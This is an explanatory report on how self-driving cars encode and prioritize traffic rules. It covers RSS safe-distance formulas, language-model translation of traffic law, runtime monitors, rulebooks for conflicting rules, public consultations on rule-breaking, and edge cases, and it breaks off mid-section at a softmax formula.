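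Researchers have formalized only a small part of any traffic code so far because, as Manas and colleagues say, encoding a whole one is arduous. They started with highways, which are easier because they have no pedestrians, crossings or oncoming traffic. Formal rules can also be used to check human drivers. When Maierhofer's group applied its rules to recordings of ordinary traffic, it found that many drivers broke them. Some of those drivers were surely in the wrong, but a formal rule can also be stricter than a court would be.

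Language models could do much of the labor. An early system, TR2MTL, used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with a person in the loop to turn German and Vienna Convention rules into metric temporal logic, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). Zin and colleagues tried to automate the translation fully. They asked GPT-4.1 to translate the twenty solid-line rules into Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and if-then rules, and people then judged the results.

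With nineteen worked examples in the prompt, the model got 12 of the 20 rules right. When the researchers first rewrote the rules in simpler, more regular English, it got 11. It got 15 with no examples but instructions to work in four stages: identify who may or must do what, describe the street scene the rule assumes, map the rule to logic, and write the code. Describing the scene probably helped because traffic rules leave so much unstated, such as that a line between two lanes separates opposing traffic. Still, the four-stage prompt got only three more rules right than the prompt with examples.

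The errors are more informative than the scores. In one rule about lanes for going straight or turning left, the plain prompt produced "and" where the law meant "or". No method captured the reasoning in a rule that forbids a driver to start overtaking because the lane is too narrow. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become an unconditional prohibition, since Prolog has no built-in "until". The model also didn't consistently rank conflicting rules, such as an emergency rule that overrides an ordinary one. GPT-4.1 turned "reasonable distance" into a predicate called "safe distance" with no number. Newer models would presumably avoid some of these mistakes, but they can't fix that one, because the legal text doesn't give a number.

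Jian and colleagues worked on a larger scale and on an earlier step, finding which laws apply to a scene. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each labeled with the road features and events it concerns. They then asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to assign the labels. Unaided, it found 96 percent of the right labels, but only 19 percent of the labels it assigned were right. For example, it often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" to provisions that mentioned traffic lights. The researchers then trained a short prompt for each of 227 labels, which raised a combined score from 0.30 to 0.80. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrong labels. The best alternative method reached 0.51.

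Next, the model had to state what a driver must and must not do in 896 types of scene. It scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on word overlap with human-written answers, about twice the score of the best alternatives. Sorting laws by scene therefore helps a great deal, but a high score doesn't mean the output is legally correct, because "must yield" and "must not yield" share most of their words. The same model did well on questions like those in a driver's license exam, so knowing the text of the law is evidently easier than applying it to a street scene.

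### Careful driving as mathematics

Besides following specific rules, drivers have a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, tried to state this duty mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), to provide a standard that engineers could verify without driving billions of test miles.

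No car can avoid every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing if the cars on both sides swerve into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is therefore meant to ensure only that the car never causes a crash and can cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It starts from five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

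The first of these becomes a formula for the safe following distance. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect, at a rate *B*. The car behind takes a reaction time ρ to respond. In the worst case it is speeding up during that time, at a rate *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b* until it stops. If the car behind starts at speed *v*ᵣ and the car in front at speed *v*ᶠ, then:

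- during the reaction time, the car behind travels *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v*ᵣ + *a*ρ;
- while braking, it travels another (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*;
- the car in front travels *v*ᶠ² / 2*B* before it stops.

The gap must cover the difference:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*ᶠ² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

For example, suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car behind takes 1 second to react, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The car behind covers 21 meters while reacting and reaches 22 m/s, so it then needs up to 22²/8 = 60.5 meters to stop. The car in front needs at least 20²/16 = 25 meters. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters, or a gap of 2.8 seconds, compared with the two seconds many driving instructors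 teach.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Reaction time | Minimum braking behind | Maximum braking in front | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 26.25 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | Unlimited | 81.5 m |

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) gives the third row's values as an example from car-following research. In the last row, the car in front could stop instantly, so the car behind has to treat it as a fixed obstacle.

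Lin and colleagues express "large enough" in the German safe-distance rule with the same formula, except that the car behind holds its speed instead of accelerating while it reacts. With the first row's values, that gives 45 meters. Two careful readings of the same idea therefore differ by 11.5 meters, and nothing in the statute settles which is right.

### What the proof covers

A safe distance is useful only with a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too small. In RSS, this rule is the proper response. During the reaction time, the car behind may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

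The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes is short. Since the car behind brakes more gently than the car in front, once it is the faster of the two it remains so until it stops. The gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink it keeps shrinking, so it is smallest either at the start or when the car behind has stopped. The formula ensures there is room at both moments. The rest of the proof is by induction. The car behind sets off with a safe gap, and a crash can't happen until the gap has become unsafe. At that moment the proper response begins, with just enough room left for it to work. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies again.

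Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. The central fact in their proof is that the point where the rear car could stop is always behind the point where the front car could. They also proved the case of two cars approaching each other in one lane.

RSS handles other vehicles one at a time. Each vehicle limits how much the car may accelerate, and the car follows the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that vehicles could be handled separately. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

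The theorem holds only if the car in front doesn't brake harder than *B* or reverse, the gap is safe at the start, and the car behind reacts in time and brakes as hard as the formula assumes. The proofs by Hasuo and by Strauss and Mitsch also require *b* to be strictly smaller than *B*. The table's second row, with 8 m/s² for both, doesn't meet that condition. The formula still works there, but it fails when *b* is larger than *B*. With 8 m/s² behind and 4 m/s² in front, it gives a safe distance of 1.25 meters, but the gap shrinks by 7.5 meters before the car behind has slowed to the speed of the car in front. A developer could make this mistake by relying on the car's excellent brakes and assuming that the car in front has weak ones.

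### The objections to RSS

The most obvious objection is that someone has to choose the numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and argue that regulators should choose them, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other. They also suggest different values for robots and people, and for wet or icy roads. If a wet road halves both braking rates in the 56.5-meter example, the safe distance rises to 92 meters. RSS still requires the judgment behind "large enough", but expressing it as a few figures lets people debate it openly, which is a real gain even if they never agree.

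Perception is a more serious problem. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if a car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead, nothing guarantees that it will obey the first rule. The theorem is about the cars' actual positions, but the software has only estimates. Extra distance can cover small errors. If the software estimates that the car in front is doing 20 m/s when it is really doing 18, that car stops in 20.25 meters instead of 25, so another 4.75 meters of gap is enough. But no extra distance makes up for a truck that the sensors miss altogether. Mobileye's answer was redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. How much this lowers the risk depends on how rarely both fail together, which has to be measured and can't be proved.

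A car can also be so cautious that it obstructs traffic. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with tighter physical limits. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to air taxis, notes that the rule assures safety but does not guarantee traffic flow. At 20 m/s, a lane of 5-meter cars carries about 1,170 cars an hour if each keeps a 56.5-meter gap, and about 2,300 if each keeps a 26.25-meter gap. If a single robotaxi keeps the longer gap in dense traffic, other drivers will merge into the gap, and each merge will force the robotaxi to slow down again.

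Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated this. They wanted the model to be "useful" as well as sound, and they rejected the idea that a careful driver must never affect anyone else, since such a driver could hardly ever change lanes. Hasuo describes ways to loosen the rules, such as letting the car swerve as well as brake, which shortens the distance it needs. Faster reactions and stronger brakes also shorten that distance, as the table shows. Some of the conflict will remain because a larger gap protects against harder braking but takes up more road.

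The five rules may also fail to capture responsible driving. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated part of RSS into their logic of obligation, they found that it would allow a car to facilitate an accident among other road users, which a careful human driver would presumably feel obliged to avoid. They concluded that RSS needs refining. One advantage of writing the rules formally is that it can expose such gaps.

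Finally, each proof covers only one of a great many types of scene. Hasuo replies that proved rules stay valid, so the collection of them can only grow, and that even an incomplete collection is useful if the car applies it as it drives.

### Constraint, training signal or monitor

A formal rule can enter the software while the car is planning, while a network is learning, or after a planner has proposed something.

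A planner can treat a rule written as an inequality as a constraint on the trajectory. Requiring *d* to stay greater than zero at a red light, for example, excludes any trajectory that stops beyond the line. A rule can also remove whole maneuvers. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that looks up the local regulations and disables overtaking when it detects a no-passing zone. If a rule may sometimes be broken, engineers can make it a penalty instead, which raises the question of how to rank rules.

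Another approach is to repair a plan that breaks a rule. In *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (2023), an ordinary planner first produces a trajectory that only has to avoid collisions. If that trajectory would break a traffic law, a second program adds constraints and produces a legal one. The researchers tested this in simulation with recorded Chinese traffic. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports driving experiments that tested trajectory repair on a real vehicle.

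Robustness can be part of the score that a network learns to improve in training, so that stopping 3 meters past the line lowers the score more than stopping 1 meter past it. People can also use formulas to label data. Lin and colleagues defined maneuvers such as "decelerate" and "change to the left lane" in temporal logic, used the definitions to label recordings of human driving, and trained two language models on the result. In 800 urban scenes, the models' first choice was collision-free more than 99 percent of the time. The test left out the traffic rules because so many of the recorded drivers had broken them.

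A monitor can check the output of a driving system that nobody can fully inspect. Hasuo describes the standard arrangement, called a simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be an end-to-end network, drives the car while a simple decision module monitors the RSS conditions. When the car is about to violate one, the module switches control to a basic controller that carries out the proper response, then switches back when the gap is safe. The proof then has to cover only the decision module and the basic controller. In scenes that no rule covers, the complex controller drives without this check.

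Monitors can also check cars from outside the driving software. Jian and colleagues put theirs in the trunks of 20 experimental cars at a national competition in China, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles. It found that 85 percent of the systems crossed lane markings illegally and that more than half failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. These figures can't be applied to commercial robotaxis, because the entrants were research systems and the organizers had designed the 15 scenes to provoke violations. But they do suggest why software needs to handle traffic rules separately, since many of these systems apparently treated other road users as objects to avoid, without accounting for who had priority.

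Lin and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a monitor on a learned driver. Their system, SanDRA, has the language model GPT-4o propose three maneuvers, ranked from best to worst. SanDRA turns each into a temporal logic formula and adds three German traffic rules: keep a safe distance, don't brake hard without reason, and obey the speed limit. It then computes all the positions and speeds the car could reach without hitting anyone or breaking the formula. If at some point none are left, it rejects the maneuver and tries the next. If all three fail, the car makes an emergency stop or brakes hard.

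They compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without formal checks, on a simulated highway. These are the results for 30 runs in dense traffic on four lanes, where SanDRA allowed for everything that other cars might do:

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps out of 30 that kept all three rules, with no collision | Distance traveled | Steps spent on emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
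| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | Not applicable |
| SanDRA, checking for collisions only | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, also checking the rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

Avoiding collisions only slightly reduced the distance the car travelled, but obeying the law reduced it much more. Even then, the car followed all three rules only about two-thirds of the time. Part of the reason is that most test runs began with the car already too close to the one in front, so it had to brake hard to open a legal gap.

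Writing the rules into the model's prompt made its choices only slightly safer, so the researchers relied on the check instead. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer. The car in the crosswalk example would have reached the pedestrian before the model replied. A much smaller model answered in 0.67 seconds.

On a simulated German street, the researchers told the model to "drive faster" as the car approached a junction with traffic lights. Its first two suggestions would have led to a collision, and SanDRA rejected them. Its third, to slow down and stay in the lane, was safe but illegal, because the car was already going too fast to keep the required distance without braking abruptly, and abrupt braking broke another rule. No maneuver on the list satisfied both, so the car made an emergency stop instead.

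## What should the car do when rules conflict?

A van has broken down on a two-lane street. A robotaxi behind it can pass at a safe distance only by crossing a solid center line, which is illegal. If it stays behind the van, it may block the street until a tow truck comes.

When rules conflict, a planner that treats every rule as a hard limit can't find a trajectory that satisfies all of them, so it stops. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, call this "freezing". In their example, a car on a partly blocked street has to yield to an ambulance, stay on its side of a double yellow line, and keep a minimum distance from everything around it. They connect the problem to news reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin, although such reports don't establish that conflicting rules were the cause.

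A planner can also create a conflict by not looking far enough ahead. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car overtakes a long truck while approaching a sign that restricts overtaking. Every step is legal until the car nears the sign, and by then it has no room to finish overtaking or return to its lane.

### Putting the rules in order

Engineers can prevent freezing by deciding in advance which rules should give way, so the car can choose what Manas and colleagues call the "lesser evil". *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a way to do this that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. They define a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and larger for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of these rules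 with a priority order.

Like robustness, such a number can still guide the car after it has broken the rule. For speeding, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent over the limit, or multiplying that time by the most the car exceeded the limit.

In one of their examples, an obstacle such as the van takes up part of the lane. There is room to squeeze past inside the lane, but only by going closer to the van than the minimum clearance. A 1 marks a violation:

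| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the van | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: drives up to the van and stops | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b*: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c*: crosses the line and passes | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| *d*: crosses the line and swings wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose getting past the van has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Then *a* is the worst choice, and *c* is better than *d*. The choice between *b* and *c* depends on the two rules in the middle. The car squeezes past if staying in the lane has priority over clearance, and crosses the line otherwise. Censi and colleagues got both results from the planner of a Renault Zoe test car by changing only the order of the rules. A wrong order can be a safety defect, and it was part of the stated cause of a 2026 recall over construction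 zones.

A rulebook can also leave the two middle rules, clearance and lane keeping, unranked against each other. One trajectory is then at least as good as another only if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-priority rule. Trajectory *b* does worse than *c* on clearance, and *c* does worse than *b* on lane keeping. The only rule above either of these is getting past the van, on which the two trajectories tie. Neither is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable, and the developer may choose either.

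This lets an authority fix the priorities it cares about and leave the others open. Censi and colleagues prove that a developer can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any existing preference, though adding a rule higher up could reverse one. Countries could therefore base their own rulebooks on an international one. nuTonomy's own software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

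### Priorities or weights?

Many planners have no priority order. They multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose the robotaxi can either wait for a long gap in oncoming traffic or pass the van now, through a shorter gap. In this invented example, each second of delay costs one point:

| Choice | Collision risk | Delay | Total if a collision costs 1 million points | Total if it costs 10 million |
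|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 in a million | 40 s | 1 + 40 = 41 | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| Pass now | 10 in a million | 5 s | 10 + 5 = 15 | 100 + 5 = 105 |

With the lower weight, the car accepts ten times the collision risk to save 35 seconds. With the higher weight, it waits, but only if the wait is short. If the long gap is five minutes away, waiting incurs 310 points, so the car passes now. That may be reasonable if a long enough delay justifies a small risk, but the designer has to foresee such cases when choosing the weight. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) criticizes weights for depending so heavily on the scenario.

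If avoiding collisions has strict priority, the car will wait however long the delay is, even five minutes to reduce the risk from 1.001 to 1.000 in a million. Halder and colleagues call strict comparison "overly sensitive" for this reason, and they sort violations into a limited number of levels to fix it. For example, exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a much higher one. The car then uses a lower-priority rule to choose between trajectories at the same level.

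Levels also make the problem much easier to compute. The usual method finds the best value for the first rule, fixes it, finds the best value for the second rule without making the first any worse, and so on down the list. Halder and colleagues instead combine all the levels into one number, giving each rule its own group of binary digits. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Collision has two levels, lack of progress has seven, and leaving the lane has four, so the rules need one, three and two digits. The score is therefore 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane:

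| What the car does | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest, and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

In this weighted sum, violations of less important rules can never add up to more than a violation of a more important one. The two lower rules together can add at most 27 points, less than the 32 for a collision. If staying in the lane had priority over progress, the same method would give waiting 5 points and the best pass 9, so the car would wait.

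Halder and colleagues tested the method with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated scenes. It took an average of 0.38 seconds on a workstation, compared with 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule method. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 5 meters in 0.38 seconds and 68 meters in 4.9 seconds. The rule-by-rule method found no solution in 51.3 percent of the scenes. In the rest, the two methods' solutions were about equally good. The faster method tries random variations on a trajectory and keeps the best one, so it can't guarantee the best possible answer.

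In one simulated scene, the car was waiting to turn left at a busy intersection when an ambulance came up behind it. Making way for an ambulance had priority over staying in the lane, so the car moved over to let it pass and then returned. It later braked hard when another driver cut in. The result depended on both the order of the rules and how the planner measured the violation. When the researchers measured only how long the car was out of its lane, not how far, the car drove off the road and never came back.

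The researchers call this minimum-violation planning and intend it as a last resort, for when ordinary planning and trajectory repair have both failed. A person or a separate checking program should then approve the maneuver. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real roads.

One fixed order of priority may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving cars, describes an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above the rules about lanes and drive against traffic. At a busy intersection, being predictable to other drivers may matter more. Engineers can handle some of these cases by writing the circumstances into a rule, as Halder and colleagues did with a rule that applies only when an ambulance is close.

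Wu and Lyu go further and argue that a fixed order prevents sensible trade-offs. Their planner first finds the smallest total violation that lets the car move at all, then compares the risks to everyone nearby. In one simulation, the car was waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approached fast from behind. The smallest violation, edging into an emergency lane, left the car in danger. When the planner also compared risks, the car drove well into the lane.

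### When is breaking a rule right?

A priority order determines what the software does in a conflict, but people still have to decide which violations to accept. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales asked about this in a 2018 consultation. One question in the launch announcement (PoliticsHome, *Law Commissions open consultation into new rules for UK’s self-driving future*) was whether an automated vehicle should cross a white line or drive onto the sidewalk to let an emergency vehicle through, as a human driver would.

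Traffic law sometimes contains its own exceptions. German law, for example, lets drivers cross a solid line in "exceptional cases". A driver who meets an exception's conditions has broken no rule, so engineers should write the exception into the rule itself. In other cases a driver breaks a rule for a good enough reason, such as avoiding a child, which lawyers may call necessity. British traffic law often uses the phrase "reasonable cause", and the law firm Burges Salmon told the commissions that this phrase hides very complicated decisions. A priority order is an attempt to make such decisions in advance. Minor offenses remain illegal even though police overlook many of them, and a priority order gives a car no reason to commit one when no other rule is at stake.

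Of the 124 people and organizations that answered the question about sidewalks, 56 percent would allow a car to drive onto one to make way for an emergency vehicle, 52 percent to avoid a collision, and 37 percent to keep traffic moving. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't measure public opinion. Many supporters added conditions, and a bus industry group suggested a maximum speed of about 5 km/h. Opponents said the car's sensors might miss someone coming out of a building and that hitting the curb could burst a tire. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80 percent said a car should never drive onto a sidewalk, and one person asked how someone who is deaf or blind would know an emergency vehicle was coming.

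Slowly making room for an ambulance is much easier to defend than swerving onto a sidewalk at speed. The need is urgent, and a car moving at walking pace can stop if someone appears. London's Metropolitan Police wanted the software to always obey the law and a person in the car to make any exceptions. A robotaxi has no one in that role, so its developer has to decide on exceptions beforehand.

### Speed limits and assertive driving

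Of the 123 respondents who answered the question about speed limits, about half wanted automated vehicles never to exceed the limit, and a similar number would allow it within the margin police already tolerate. In a separate poll of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a British motoring organization, 68 percent supported exceeding the limit to keep traffic flowing and 85 percent supported it for safety, for example to overtake quickly and avoid a collision.

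Supporters had a serious safety argument. Transport Canada told the commissions that differences in speed between vehicles going the same way can contribute significantly to collisions. Claims Journal's 2017 report *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* says American drivers routinely exceed the limit by 10 to 15 mph, so a law-abiding car may be much slower than everyone around it. The insurer Zurich noted that safety improved on a Scottish road after the limit for trucks rose from 40 to 50 mph. But those trucks were obeying the new limit, so this is an argument for changing the law.

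The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British road safety group, argued against speeding. It pointed out that the police margin of 10 percent plus 2 mph exists because measuring devices are imperfect and police concentrate on serious cases. It also doubted that a manufacturer could escape liability after deliberately programming a car to break the law. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation center, predicted that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers competed for customers. With the police margin, a 30 mph limit becomes 35, which gives the car 36 percent more energy in a crash. Routine, deliberate speeding therefore seems hard to justify, even if a rare emergency might call for it.

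Waymo's experience in San Francisco offers a better argument for driving more like people do. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, says the company has been making its cars "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic. One passenger once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Ludwick's example of the new behavior involves a stopped delivery truck. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and Waymo's cars now go around the truck as a person would.

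Some of the incidents in the article don't involve a conflict between rules. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign, and their account doesn't suggest that another rule required the turn. A resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, though the company says its cars are designed to stop fully. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that Waymo confirmed such observations, but in Bindley's account Ludwick confirmed only the general change in style and declined to discuss specific incidents. It is therefore unclear which violations Waymo intended.

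A car can be more assertive without breaking the law, for example by taking its turn promptly at a four-way stop. This can still worry people. One pedestrian was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. But if a car always gives way, others can take advantage of it. Charles Fox, who studies how pedestrians and automated vehicles interact, told the commissions that a car known to be completely safe would never make progress, and that it therefore needs a small but credible chance of hitting someone. Of the 125 respondents on this subject, about 60 strongly opposed letting cars edge through pedestrians in a way that might injure someone, and about 30 saw a case for it. Others suggested audible warnings or routes that avoid crowds, and these would be better to try first.

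Self-driving cars can adapt to local customs without copying them. In the "Pittsburgh left", drivers let one oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green. According to Claims Journal, Carnegie Mellon University taught its cars to wait a second or more for the intersection to clear before moving. This is legal and avoids a crash with a driver who expects to turn first.

The case for always obeying the law is strongest when breaking it would mainly save time, as with speeding or rolling through a stop sign. It is much weaker when obeying one rule means breaking another or blocking people who need to get through. The broken-down van is an example of the latter, provided the car can see that the other lane is clear.

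### Collisions that nothing can prevent

Sometimes every available trajectory might end in a collision. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring such outcomes by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car at least slows down as much as it can. But reducing harm can conflict with avoiding blame. They tested their planner in a scene where two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly toward the car. The car was traveling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 meters to stop.

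When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake, so the impact was slower. When collisions that were the car's fault counted as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. The second ranking matches the idea behind RSS, that a car must never cause a crash, but here it led to a harder impact.

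Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set some limits on these choices. Cars must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. They must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission concluded that engineers can't standardize a true choice between one life and another. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, said in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that "programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It didn't explain exactly how to distinguish the two.

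Like Roff, many respondents to the British consultation thought such dilemmas were the wrong thing to worry about. Insurers wanted cars to avoid situations where a crash is likely, and Transport Systems Catapult expected that swerving would extremely rarely be the best response on 30 mph streets. Censi and colleagues disagree and call trolley problems something to solve "in a split second". But their own test had to limit braking artificially to make a crash unavoidable. Braking at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, the car would have stopped in less than 6 meters and hit nothing. Developers need a policy for unavoidable crashes, but better brakes, lower speeds near hidden pedestrians, and more room for cyclists will probably prevent far more injuries.

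### Who should set the priorities?

Researchers have to rank the rules for every experiment, and their choices can be surprising. In Wu and Lyu's simulations, the only rule the car could never break was to stay on the drivable surface. When rules conflicted, it could break the rule to keep 2 meters away from a pedestrian. That ranking may be acceptable for testing an algorithm, but it would be controversial for a city's robotaxis.

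Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not set the priorities that concern safety and liability. They want national or global regulations to set them after public discussion, leaving the details to manufacturers. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted guidance for programming cars to be public and independently reviewed. Many British respondents also thought government should decide. One fear was that manufacturers would use ethics for marketing. Fox reported informal talks with a carmaker interested in matching its cars' assertiveness to its brand. A car dealers' association disagreed, trusting competition to improve the choices.

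Of the 115 respondents who answered a question about whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, 71 said yes and 11 said no. One respondent pointed out that accident investigators could use a detailed policy to tell whether a car had malfunctioned or had done what its developer intended. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, warned that a policy is of limited value unless tests show that the car can recognize the situations the policy covers.

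Government is the best candidate to set the most important priorities, because the people at risk include pedestrians and other drivers who never chose the car. It would still have to settle questions that split the respondents, such as speeding. A regulator could read a rulebook and change the order of its priorities, but an end-to-end network may contain no explicit order, so the regulator would have to infer one from tests.

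## How does the car handle situations it was not prepared for?

A ranked set of rules helps a car only if it interprets the street correctly. If the software mistakes floodwater for wet asphalt, it will apply the wrong rules. Engineers call unusual situations edge cases, and a robotaxi has to handle some that nobody listed in advance.

### Kinds of surprise

| Kind | Example | What the software may get wrong |
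|---|---|---|
| Unknown object | A sofa that has fallen off a truck | It has no label for the object and can't predict how it will move |
| Known object in an odd setting | A person lying in the road | It learned to recognize people mainly from examples of them standing or walking |
| Person who breaks the rules | A pedestrian crossing far from any crosswalk | It predicts that the person will wait |
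| Temporary rule | A police officer waving traffic through a red light | It obeys the light |
| Degraded sensing | Low sun, fog, or dirt on a camera | It treats what it can't see as empty road |
| Road that no longer matches the map | Lanes that a road crew has moved | It follows a lane that is no longer there |

Real events often combine several of these. Floodwater can hide lane markings, close a road that the map shows as open, and lead drivers to use the wrong side of the street. A construction zone can combine moved lanes with a worker's hand signals. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might drive into freeway construction zones at speed.

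### Why a large fleet meets rare events all the time

Suppose something happens once in every million miles of driving. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 77 years. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) estimates that Waymo's driverless cars covered more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. At that rate, the fleet would encounter the event about 100 times, or once every two days. That averages 3.3 times a week, so the chance of at least one in a given week is 1 − e^(−3.3), or 96 percent.

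Much rarer events matter too, because there are so many kinds of them. If there were 1,000 kinds, each happening once in 100 million miles on average, the fleet would meet about 1,000 such events in the same seven months, or nearly five a day. Some kinds would occur several times, but each would have an e^(−1) chance of not occurring at all, so about 370 of the 1,000 would still be new. After 270 million miles, Waymo's total by early October, about 67 would still be new.

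These figures assume that events affect each car independently, but a storm can reach hundreds of cars within an hour. Because the cars run much the same software, they are likely to share weaknesses.

### Generating scenes that nobody has recorded

Developers try to use simulation to cover the kinds of situations the car was not prepared for. The simplest method is to change a recording of a real drive, for example by having a pedestrian step out half a second later. A search program can then vary the timing, positions and speeds and keep the versions in which the car comes closest to crashing. This finds failures much faster than random variation. The physical limits in *ScenePilot* are useful here because developers learn little about the planner from a crash that no driver could have avoided.

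A newer method uses a generative model, which is a network trained on driving video. Given a description such as "flooded street at dusk", it produces artificial camera images and sometimes lidar readings. As the simulated car moves, the model generates what the car's sensors would detect next. This is especially useful for end-to-end networks, which take sensor data as input and so can't be tested on a list of objects.

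The physics in a generated scene may be wrong, so a car that handles simulated water well may still mishandle real water. Someone also has to think of including floods, since a program that only varies the movements of pedestrians will never produce one. Developers can't work out the failure rate on the road from simulation alone, because it depends on how often the car meets a real flood, which the simulator can't measure. If a car fails in 1 of every 100 simulated floods and meets a real flood once in 100,000 miles, it will fail about once in 10 million miles. If it meets one every 10,000 miles, it will fail ten times as often.

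### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

For the remaining surprises, the car has to notice on the road that something is unusual. An ordinary neural network isn't good at this. A typical classifier gives an object a score *z* for each label it knows, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

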